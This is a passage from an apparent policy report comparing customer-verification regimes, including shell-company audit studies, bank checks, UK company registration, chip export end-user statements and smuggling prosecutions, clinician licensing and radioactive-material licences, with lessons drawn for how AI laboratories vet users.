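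Some of the strictest firms were in tax havens. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms there, on average, to get one offer that didn't require ID, compared with about eight in rich developed countries. Several places that license and regulate these firms had near-perfect compliance. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* concludes that compliance appears to depend on how vigilantly governments regulate and audit the firms. Firms in poorer countries also complied more often than those in rich ones, so the checks can't be very expensive.

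A dishonest customer needs only one careless firm. If each request has an 8.4% chance of success, the rate in the international sample, and the chances are independent, a customer who sends 12 requests has about a 65% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.916¹²), and one who sends 25 has about an 89% chance.

The experiment was repeated in 2020 and 2021, by which time many governments had tightened their laws. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, reported that 10% of requests led to an offer without ID, compared with 8.7% a decade earlier. The two groups of firms were different, so this isn't good evidence that things got worse, but it is hard to see any improvement. They also quote FATF's president, who complained that most banks and companies take a "basic tick-box approach".

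### Banks and risky customers

Banks face much heavier penalties than the firms that set up companies, so they might be expected to check customers better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) registered real companies around the world and sent 5,000 banks more than 15,000 requests to open accounts for these companies. Some of the companies came from countries with a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing, and others came from low-risk places.

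The banks barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies when replying, offering accounts or identifying owners. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) gives more detail on the early results. Companies with a high risk of terrorist financing were refused or ignored more often, but banks tended to accept or reject them outright without looking into them more closely. About a third of the replies that asked for documents didn't specify that the ID had to be the beneficial owner's, so those banks might have accepted an employee's passport.

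Greed doesn't explain the results well either, because the banks were no keener on a company with revenue of $30 million than on one with $500,000. Findley and colleagues think that banks may just follow a routine and send everyone the same list of documents. An AI laboratory that handles thousands of applications could easily do the same, particularly if it automates its reviews.

The experiment covers only the first few emails. A bank that sends everyone the same list might still examine the documents properly when they arrive, and TD's record suggests that monitoring after the account opens matters at least as much. The researchers also did not measure how many criminals the prospect of a check had already deterred.

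### Britain's company register, before and after checks

For years, anyone could register a British company without proving who they were. Directors and owners submitted their own details, and Companies House, the government registrar, published them with almost no checking. Knowingly or recklessly filing false information was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The system therefore depended on attestations backed by a criminal penalty.

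The results were poor. Findley and colleagues found obviously false entries, including a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven" and a Mr XXXXXX. The government announced its first successful prosecution for false company information only in 2018. The defendant, Kevin Brewer, had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was. He was much easier to catch than a fraudster because he had told the politicians what he had done. A court ordered him to pay more than £12,000.

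Identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025, with a year for existing companies to comply. The rule covers directors and people with significant control. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that a person with significant control can be anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint directors, or can influence key decisions in another way. People can verify themselves online through a government service or use an authorised agent, such as an accountant.

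A year later, around 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement. Verified people held more than 12 million appointments, though one person can hold several.

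Prosecutions have come much faster than under the old system. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first court cases over the new duty in September, ten months after the rule began. These cases are easier to bring because the registrar's own records show when a verification is missing. To convict someone of a false filing under the old law, a prosecutor had to prove that the information was wrong and that the person knew it or didn't care.

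It is too early to say whether the checks have reduced fraud. The published figures count completed checks, and honest directors who want to avoid a fine would produce a high completion rate whether or not fraud fell. The most useful evidence would be the number of suspicious companies that closed, or never opened, because someone had to prove their identity. Verification also doesn't stop real people from letting a gang use their names, just as identity checks don't stop people from selling verified bank or AI accounts.

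The reform should still help AI laboratories, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use business registration as evidence. Before November 2025, a British company number showed little more than that someone had filled in a form and paid a small fee. The number should now be traceable to at least one real person, whom a laboratory can ban or an investigator can question.

### Why seizures say little about deterrence

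Critics of anti-money-laundering rules often point out how little criminal money the authorities seize. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion through the financial system in 2009, and that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of such money, which would be about $3 billion. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1%. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost banks and other businesses over a hundred times what the authorities recover.

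Each estimate divides money seized by an estimate of criminal income, and both numbers are unreliable. Countries keep incomplete records of seizures, and some recorded seizures came from ordinary police work unrelated to any bank's report. Criminal income is even harder to measure. The UN agency combined earlier estimates of very uneven quality, and Europol relied on a separate study of illegal markets. Much criminal income also never needs laundering. For example, a drug dealer who takes £100,000 in cash may hand £70,000 of it to his supplier.

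Still, the true share seized would have to be many times higher than estimated to be large. If the UN agency had overestimated laundering by a factor of five, the share would rise only to 1%.

The estimates also can't measure deterrence, because the seizure rate leaves out money that criminals never tried to deposit. Suppose criminals want to put £1 billion through a country's banks, but customer checks deter them from depositing £400 million of it. If the police seize £6 million of the remaining £600 million, the seizure rate is 1%. If the country abolished the checks and the police seized £10 million of the full £1 billion, the rate would still be 1%, even though an extra £400 million had entered the banks.

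That is a reason to distrust the critics' figure, but it isn't evidence that the checks work. Criminals might have moved the £400 million through cryptocurrency or as cash instead, with no effect on the crimes themselves. Findley and colleagues similarly objected to counting prosecutions or seizures, because those counts leave out violations that nobody notices. They sent out test customers so they could count failures directly.

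### What AI laboratories could copy

Laboratories already ask applicants what they plan to do, and they can compare the answers with later use, as banks do and as the proposed checks for biology models would. They could also fairly easily copy banks' search for beneficial owners. If a new security firm has a verified director but an unexplained foreign owner, a laboratory should ask the same questions a bank would.

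Monitoring would be harder for an AI laboratory than for a bank, because the money a bank worries about passes through the bank itself. The bank can see that £900,000 has arrived when it expected £50,000, and can sometimes freeze the money before it leaves. A laboratory sees only the request for an exploit, not the break-in, and it can't take the exploit back after supplying it.

Banks also share a legal duty to check their customers, so someone who fails one bank's checks should meet similar checks at the next, even if the experiments suggest that persistence helps. AI laboratories mostly set their own rules, and one with strict checks may lose honest customers to a competitor with looser ones. A government could reduce the pressure to loosen checks by requiring the same minimum from every laboratory. But only a few laboratories sell the most capable models, so a liar has far fewer places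 to try than someone seeking a shell company among thousands of firms.

The third difference is that banks report to a dedicated agency, FinCEN, while AI laboratories can only call the police or warn each other. If a launderer spreads his deposits across five banks, each may see only a small oddity, but FinCEN can combine their reports. A hacker who splits his work among three laboratories might escape notice at all of them. An agency for AI reports would need staff who understood them and firm rules on what laboratories should send. Banks have a reason to report too much, because regulators punish a missed report far more readily than an unnecessary one. A laboratory in the same position might report Pike every time she tested a bank.

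Laboratories could use the researchers' method without waiting for any law. A laboratory could hire outsiders to submit 200 applications with deliberate flaws, such as an invented employer or a hidden owner, without telling the reviewers. If reviewers approved 20, the laboratory could estimate that roughly 6 to 15% of such applications get through, allowing for chance. Professional fraudsters might succeed more often than the testers, but the laboratory would have a measured error rate to publish.

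## End-user statements in export controls

American sellers of advanced AI chips also have to decide whether to trust customers they don't know. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China, so a Chinese buyer may get a company in another country to order them. The seller asks that company for an end-user statement, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. AI laboratories ask applicants similar questions, but chips are physical objects, so a government officer can later visit the buyer and count them. A false statement can also lead to 20 years in prison. Despite the inspections and penalties, smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China.

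### From the order to the inspection

Suppose a server maker in California receives a $30 million order for 100 servers from a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia. The buyer signs a statement that it will use the servers itself, in Johor, and won't send them to China. The statement usually isn't sworn, but lying in it can still be a crime. US export regulations prohibit false statements made to get goods exported, including those that reach the government through someone else, such as the seller. No such rule covers a false answer to an AI laboratory.

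After receiving the statement, the seller still has to look for warning signs, such as a buyer with no history in the business or a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. For AI chips, it should also ask whether the buyer's data centre has enough power and cooling to run them. If something looks wrong, the seller needs an explanation before shipping, and it can't protect itself by avoiding the answer. Export law is stricter than copyright law in this respect.

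Whether the order needs a licence depends on the product, the destination and who is behind the buyer. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a think tank's policy brief, describes May guidance requiring a licence to sell high-end AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. FDD thinks American firms may have been selling to such subsidiaries for over a year. If a company in Shenzhen owns the Johor buyer, the buyer has a good reason to hide it. More orders may soon need licences. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported in December that the Commerce Department would require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for some American firms.

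Officials can visit a buyer before deciding on a licence, but they seldom do. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces these controls, processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In the fiscal year that ended that September, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before licensing and the rest after the goods had left.

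The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how officials check on exported goods. A specialist picks a risky export from shipping records. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, then visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as intended. The check is rated favourable if everything is in order, unfavourable if there are signs of a violation, and unverified if the officer couldn't finish, for instance because nobody could find the company. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist should put the buyer on a watch list so that its next licence application gets a closer look.

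The specialist also notifies the foreign government or the company before the visit, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. This notice may be unavoidable, since American officers have no right to enter a Malaysian warehouse on their own authority.

### Penalties for buyers and sellers

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On the Johor order, that would be $60 million. The bureau generally doesn't have to prove that the offender knew about the violation, so a seller can be penalized for an honest mistake, just as a customer can be liable for one under a warranty. Criminal cases require a wilful violation and carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

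Prosecutors can charge the person who signed the false statement, brokers, freight companies, the seller and its employees, including foreigners who acted entirely abroad. The bureau can also ban an offender from taking part in American exports.

The bureau counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total included $108 million in civil penalties, of which $95 million came from one American seller, Cadence Design Systems.

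Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, supplied about $45 million of software and equipment to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. The United States had already put the university on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, because of its suspected role in nuclear weapons research. Cadence's records listed the customer under an alias, Central South CAD Center, but some of the company's staff in China knew it was the university. One sales manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million, including a civil penalty.

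The paperwork gave a false name, and the employees best placed to notice were helping to hide it. A duty to look for warning signs therefore does little if the people who see them earn money from the sale. An AI laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping sales staff out of decisions about who gets access to a tier.

Seven months later, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, settled a similar case for $252 million. The bureau called this the statutory maximum, but it was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue.

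### Three cases about AI servers

Nearly everything in the following table is an allegation, and only one of the seven defendants has pleaded guilty.

| Defendants | Amount | Alleged route to China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | A $170 million order, never completed | Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun | About $2.5 billion of servers | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies the charges; Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them |
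| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested in October 2026 |

The first case is the clearest example of false end-user statements. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers weren't going to China, and later paid more than $20 million toward the order.

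When the seller wanted to discuss a compliance review, English asked it to copy in Zheng and Kelly. The seller pointed out that Zheng's company was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through. Two months later, English allegedly signed another end-user certification, for 500 servers, in the name of a second Thai company. He sent it to the same seller, and that order also failed.

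The seller and the chipmaker prevented the export by checking the answers, not by relying on the signed certificates. The consequences of the failed first order were evidently too small to deter the group from trying again. Prosecutors did not say how investigators had discovered the scheme when they announced the charges.

The second case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker that Liaw co-founded. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user. The defendants and that company's executives allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance team false records, while a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way in a few weeks in spring 2025.

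Super Micro audited the buyer that August. By then the real servers had gone, so the group allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. It later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing for that visit by removing serial-number labels with a hair dryer and sticking them onto replicas. According to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the inspecting officer (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Prosecutors didn't say how this scheme came to light either. Super Micro isn't a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported Liaw's denial.

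An officer who counts boxes and reads their labels still relies partly on what the buyer wrote. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have exposed the dummies in minutes.

The third and newest case is that of Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers by using false paperwork and shipping them through third countries, which Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, names as Malaysia and Singapore. The FBI says he sold the servers to the Chinese government.

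### How often officials look

The chance of a visit is small. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 174 post-shipment checks for 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year, or about one check for every 10,000. In 2022, the rate was one for every 33,000.

The bureau objected to a similar comparison in the earlier audit, which covered exports related to Russia and Belarus. It pointed out that most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority or too harmless to inspect. The objection is fair, because a shipment of AI servers must be far more likely to get a visit than a shipment of soybeans, though neither audit gives a rate for chips.

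Of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in the bureau's system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 other cases, the check had an unfavorable result but staff hadn't put the Chinese companies on the watch list.

The Russia and Belarus audit found the same problem. One company ignored a request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended adding it to a public list of companies the bureau can't verify, but nobody nominated it. Another company went on the internal watch list 706 days after its check closed. A failed check deters nobody if the company can go on ordering. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if the staff who investigate misuse don't tell the staff who approve renewals what they find.

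That audit also gives results for 676 checks from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, of which 38 (5.6%) were rated unfavourable and 94 (13.9%) unverified. The bureau argued that a combined rate of almost 20% shows the checks work. The checks clearly do find problems, but specialists choose suspicious shipments, so the rate isn't an estimate of how many buyers lie. A favourable rating may also only mean that the buyer prepared well. The unfavourable rate was higher in the State Department's separate checks on arms exports, at just under a third of cases closed in 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

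The bureau also blamed a lack of staff. In the period the auditors examined, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations. It had 12 officers in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). Officers abroad did about 88% of the 1,840 checks in that fiscal year. If there were 12 of them, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week, often in several countries. The legal news site Mondaq reported that the bureau asked Congress for 40 more for 2027. GAO, Congress's audit office, had found that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

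### How many chips get through

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they combined public reports of smuggling with judgements about how much those reports missed. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025.

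The Super Micro case suggests that the bottom of the first range is too low. If each chip costs about $40,000 including its share of the server, $2.5 billion buys 62,500 chips. The purchases were spread over 2024 and 2025, but even if only a quarter of those chips went to China in 2024, that would be more than 15,000 from one group. This estimate depends on a rough price and on the indictment being accurate.

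### Why heavy penalties haven't stopped it

The trade is extremely profitable. In a draft message that prosecutors quote, Kelly described "millions of dollars in profits per order". If a broker expects to make $3 million from an order and thinks he has a 2% chance of going to prison, prison would have to seem as bad as losing $150 million to deter him. Few people fear prison that much, which fits the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does.

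The broker can also lower his odds of being caught by putting other people between himself and the seller. The company that signs the end-user statement may exist only to sign it. If he divides the business into 20 shipments and each has a 1% chance of being inspected, there is an 82% chance that none is inspected. If one is, he can abandon that company and use another, as English allegedly did with his second Thai buyer.

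Many of the people involved live outside the United States. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, but police arrested Zheng, who lives in Hong Kong, in March, and he appeared in a California court the next day. An American court can do little to a Chinese company that receives the chips unless the company has staff or money within the court's reach. The government therefore collects penalties most easily from American sellers, as it does from banks.

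Some chips may reach Chinese users without anyone lying. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A sale within the United States generally needs no export licence, so the original seller may never have asked for an end-user statement.

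### What the statements are still good for

The statements may still deter some buyers, but nobody has counted those who decided not to sign one. Honest sellers also have a strong reason to read them carefully. Cadence's penalty was about three times what it had earned from the sales, and Liaw's alleged scheme had to deceive a compliance team large enough to run its own audits. Exporters who ask the bureau for advice are probably trying to comply, and it answered 35,516 of their questions by phone and email in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 5,000 more than the year before.

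The questions on an end-user statement also give the seller something to check. If English had only ordered servers for delivery to Bangkok, the chipmaker would have had no named end user to look for. He did name one, and before any servers left the country, that claim turned out to be unverifiable.

A signed certification also helps prosecutors, who would otherwise have to prove what a group of brokers privately planned for goods that never left the country. They can instead prove who signed the statement and when, and then show that he knew it was false. In this case they also have the group's messages. Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China in writing, and then reassured him that "no one can hold it as evidence".

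Sometimes the case rests entirely on a false document. The bureau's list of convictions includes Iddris Ibrahim, who filed false export information for a stolen-car smuggling operation. He received six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine, far short of 20 years in prison. Irvin Rodarte, also on the list, went to prison for 27 months for making false statements while buying guns, among other crimes. American gun buyers must state on a federal form, which they fill in at a private shop, whether they are the real buyer. Congress made it a crime to lie to the dealer, as it did with lies to banks.

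### Asking the chip where it is

A chip could also report its own location, which would make the buyer's promise to keep it in Johor less important. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a way to do this in 2024. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

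Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

distance = 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres

where the division by two allows for the journey there and back. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from the Johor data centre in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres, which rules out China. A chip in southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, couldn't reply in less than 13 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer unless someone has copied its key.

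The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification on advanced chips before export and made exporters report any found in the wrong place. Nvidia objected to compulsory controls built into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. That summer, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained tracking or back doors. Customers who suspect that a chip could be used against them may buy from someone else. Nvidia developed optional location software later that year.

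The method also has technical gaps. A smuggler could keep a chip offline, although an exporter could send an inspector after a long silence. Chips already sold may lack a suitable key or need a software update that a smuggler won't install. Still, a daily automatic check would cover far more chips than 12 officers could visit, and dummy servers would fail it.

However, location verification can't identify who is using a chip. A company in Shenzhen could rent the Johor servers over the internet, and the check would correctly show that every chip was in Malaysia. The seller would still have to ask the buyer who its customers are.

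## Licences for clinicians and for dangerous materials

A chip smuggler can abandon the company that signed his end-user statement and use another for the next order, but a doctor who loses her licence can't replace it so easily. She spent about a decade earning it, and a board in another state will want to know why she lost it before issuing a new one. An AI laboratory might therefore do well to rely on professional licences where they exist.

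A doctor has already passed licensing exams before she promises an AI laboratory anything. Her name is on a public register, so anyone can check her licence without relying on documents she supplies. For as long as she practises, a licensing board can investigate complaints about her and end her career by revoking her licence.

Suppose a doctor earns $250,000 a year and could earn $90,000 outside medicine. Losing her licence for ten years would cost her $1.6 million, far more than an AI company could collect from most people under a contract, and nobody would have to sue her. But this threat works only if the licensing board considers lying to an AI company a matter for discipline. Boards punish dishonesty mostly when it involves patients, prescriptions or the licence itself.

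### Checking that a doctor is a doctor

Ruth Ellison, a fictional family doctor in Columbus, Ohio, wants to use an AI product for clinicians. The seller should first check the state medical board's online register, which shows her licence status and usually any public disciplinary action. Without a valid state licence, she can't lawfully treat patients in Ohio.

Ellison also has a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the federal government gives to health professionals and organisations, mainly for billing. The government warns that an NPI doesn't show that someone is licensed.

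To prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids, a doctor needs a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registration as well as a state licence. The registration depends on her authority under state law, so a doctor whose state licence is suspended should lose her registration too. Some doctors have no registration because they never prescribe these drugs, so an AI company that required one would turn honest people away.

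An impostor could copy most of these details. The NPI registry is free to search, and an entry typically includes a practice address and often a state licence number. Doximity, an online network for American clinicians, builds placeholder profiles from the public NPI data, and new members find theirs by entering their name or number. The last digit of an NPI is a check digit, which catches typing errors but not someone who copies a real number.

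The company therefore has to check that the number belongs to the person presenting it. It could compare Ellison's name and face with a government ID, or send a code to her hospital email address. Two doctors may share a name, and a receptionist may be able to read a doctor's email, but both checks together would stop most people who had only found her number online.

### What AI products offer clinicians

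OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* (2026) describes a free version of ChatGPT for physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. An applicant needs a National Provider Identifier (NPI) and a licence that an outside company can verify. She then confirms that she is a licensed clinician and accepts the services agreement. Her confirmation is unsworn and matters less than the outside company's check.

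In return, she gets medical literature searches with citations, help drafting referral letters, and credits towards the continuing education doctors must complete. She can also sign an agreement that allows her to enter patients' health information. OpenAI doesn't list looser safeguards among the benefits, so her status seems to give her a different product, but not answers that the ordinary ChatGPT would refuse to give.

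OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching medical literature, also uses the NPI. Mayo Clinic's *Does the Library subscribe to Open Evidence?* tells staff that they need an NPI to open a free account and an account to search. In its terms as of June 2025, OpenEvidence said only that it "may attempt to verify" what people entered when they registered. *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026), published by its competitor iatroX, found in November that the terms also accepted other professional licence numbers but excluded access from Britain and the European Union. Anyone can look up a British doctor on a public register, so the exclusion probably isn't due to doubts about doctors' identities.

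Doximity similarly offers its AI tool, Doximity Ask, free to verified American clinicians. Doximity and OpenEvidence both make money from drug companies that want to reach prescribers. That gives them a commercial reason to check who their users are, but not necessarily to catch every impostor.

A light check is reasonable for these products because someone who lies to get in gains little more than a better search tool. It would be much less reasonable for an AI lab to use the same check to unlock detailed answers about lethal drug doses, which a toxicologist may need. Some people would then have a strong and dangerous motive to borrow a doctor's number.

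### Optional and compulsory checks on prescriptions

Doctors are also gatekeepers, since they decide who gets opioids. Nearly every American state has a prescription-monitoring database, which records the controlled drugs each patient has received. A doctor can use it to check whether a patient has already collected painkillers from several other doctors.

Few doctors checked prescription databases when checking was optional. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that fewer than one in ten Florida physicians had created a login a year after the state's database opened. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

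Buchmueller and Carey used a random 5% sample of patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, to test whether this made a difference. Between 2007 and 2013, 17 states introduced databases that doctors could ignore, and ten required doctors to check in at least some circumstances. The researchers compared changes in opioid use in these states with changes elsewhere over the same period.

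The optional databases did not reduce any of their measures of misuse. Compulsory checks reduced several of them.

| Among Medicare patients taking opioids | Change after checks became compulsory |
|---|---|
| Got opioids from five or more prescribers in six months | Down 8% |
| Got opioids from five or more pharmacies in six months | Down 16% |
| Had overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | Down 6% |
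| Had four or more appointments as a new patient in six months | Down 14% |
| Suffered opioid poisoning | No statistically significant change |

These are relative changes in fairly rare behaviour. About 2.3% of opioid users in the sample had five or more prescribers, so an 8% reduction brings that to roughly 2.1%. Buchmueller and Carey (2018) reached the same conclusions about optional and compulsory databases in the journal version, published a year later.

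The lack of a clear effect on poisonings is disappointing, since preventing them is much of the laws' purpose. The estimate was negative but imprecise, so the laws may have prevented some. Patients may also have found opioids elsewhere. Some appear to have crossed state lines to see doctors who couldn't look up their history, although that result was only borderline significant.

Five states required a check whether or not the doctor was suspicious, while three required one only if she was. The broader laws seemed to do more to reduce the quantities patients obtained. Suspicion is a poor trigger for a check because people who lie well don't arouse it, so laboratories have another reason to check some customers at random.

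Pain patients with good reasons for large doses don't seem to have suffered much. Among cancer patients, the share getting large quantities rose after checks became compulsory, perhaps because doctors felt safer prescribing once they had seen a clean record. Records can help honest applicants too. A laboratory might approve Joan Pike faster if it could see that she had used another company's models for two years without trouble.

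### Nurses with bought diplomas

A licence is only as reliable as the evidence the licensing board used to issue it. To become a registered nurse in Florida, a candidate must graduate from an approved programme that includes clinical training and then pass a national exam. Operation Nightingale, a federal investigation, found that nursing schools in South Florida had been selling diplomas.

The first prosecutions became public in January 2023. McKnight's, a trade publication for care providers, reported that three schools had allegedly sold about 7,600 diplomas for an average of $15,000, and that about 2,400 of the buyers had passed licensing exams. Thirty defendants were convicted in that phase. The Justice Department's *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II* announced a second round in September 2025, covering about 7,300 more diplomas. The schools had state authority to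 issue diplomas at the time, so a board that checked a school would have found it genuine.

The largest single case involved Carleen Noreus, a nurse who helped run two of the schools. According to the Justice Department's *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty*, she was responsible for 2,956 fraudulent diplomas, and about 2,274 of the people who obtained them passed the exam. Their pass rate was 77%, compared with about 32% in the first phase. Miami Herald's *Nursing school operator pleads guilty to selling fake diplomas in South Florida* attributes many of the passes to coaching and earlier nursing experience. So the exam stopped many buyers, but people could pass it without the clinical training their diplomas described.

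Many buyers in the wider scheme were already licensed practical nurses who wanted to become registered nurses. Registered nurses typically earn about $25,000 a year more, so a $15,000 diploma could pay for itself within eight months. Lying carried little immediate risk because the school itself would confirm the lie.

Prosecutors linked one of Noreus's former students to a death. They alleged that she had studied for only a couple of months before passing the exam, and that she later failed to get prompt help for a patient with an irregular heartbeat at a St. Louis hospital. The hospital dismissed her in 2023. This was the first death the prosecutor had alleged in cases against about 50 defendants. He estimated that students had paid more than $220 million for 15,000 diplomas.

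The sellers received most of the punishment. Stanton Witherspoon, who recruited students for Noreus, went to prison for more than three years in a case involving another school. Noreus pleaded guilty to two conspiracy charges, each carrying a maximum sentence of 20 years. Her lawyer complained to the jury that she was on trial and the nurses weren't. Licensing boards had to deal with the buyers, and Morgan Lewis' *Fraud Scheme Alert for Healthcare Providers* (2023) reported that Delaware had already annulled 26 licences.

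An AI company that looked up one of these nurses would have found a real person with a valid licence. The false statement was in the licence application, which the company couldn't see. The investigation began in 2019 with a tip from Maryland. But the buyers had obtained licences under their own names, so the boards could find them once investigators identified the schools. A company that relies on a licence should therefore keep checking the register.

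### Licences for radioactive material

Hospitals, oil companies and construction firms use radioactive material that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 40 state governments license the organisations that hold it. Unlike a medical board, which licenses people, these regulators have to decide whether an organisation is genuine and needs the material.

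GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes how the congressional auditors applied for licences in the names of three fictitious companies. Regulators refused two after officials looked closely at the companies during site visits. The third company got a licence because the visiting official accepted its assurances, and sellers then agreed to supply it. All three regulators had sent someone, as the rules required, so the outcomes depended on how carefully the official questioned what the company said.

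In 2019, the NRC updated the guidance that regulators must follow, which now requires them to visit every applicant they don't know and ask how it would keep the material secure. GAO accepted that this addressed its recommendation on security reviews.

Weaknesses among sellers were harder to fix. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that in a further test in 2022, GAO used counterfeit licences to place orders with two sellers, though it didn't take delivery. A third order failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake. The NRC reminded sellers to verify licences, and its staff proposed a rule requiring them to confirm more of their customers' licences with a regulator. The commissioners split two to two, and the NRC dropped the rule in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). GAO still listed two of its 2016 recommendations as open in early 2026.

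The NRC is loosening some of its other checks. Employees who can reach the most dangerous quantities of radioactive material without an escort must pass a background investigation, which their employers must repeat every ten years. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes ending the repeat investigations because none had led an employer to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement began in 2013. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

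A check that has caught nobody in 13 years looks like a poor use of money. It could still have deterred someone, though a check that comes once a decade is easy to forget. Employers can already withdraw access as soon as they learn of a problem, which may be why the later investigations find nothing. The equivalent for a laboratory would be to ask employers to report departures and dismissals promptly, and to put less emphasis on rechecking every user's passport.

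The same proposal would change how the NRC checks a sworn declaration. Each organisation appoints a reviewing official, who decides which colleagues are trustworthy enough for access. The organisation must certify under oath or affirmation that this official is trustworthy. The NRC would still require the oath, but organisations would no longer send it in, and inspectors would look for it instead. A university that vouches for its biologists to OpenAI makes only a contractual promise, and OpenAI has no inspectors with legal powers to visit the campus.

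For some lower-risk uses, such as portable gauges, the NRC would rely mostly on the applicant's word. Under its *Modernizing NRC Regulations for Byproduct Material Use* (2026), a company could register, pay a fee and submit a "certification of understanding" instead of applying for an individual licence. AI laboratories similarly reserve their closest reviews for the most capable models. This approach makes sense as long as the low-risk group is identified correctly.

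### How often boards punish doctors

Medical boards seldom discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards counted roughly 4,000 disciplined doctors in 2017, when nearly a million held active licences, a rate of about 0.4%. Most doctors presumably do nothing that warrants discipline, so the low rate doesn't prove that boards are lax.

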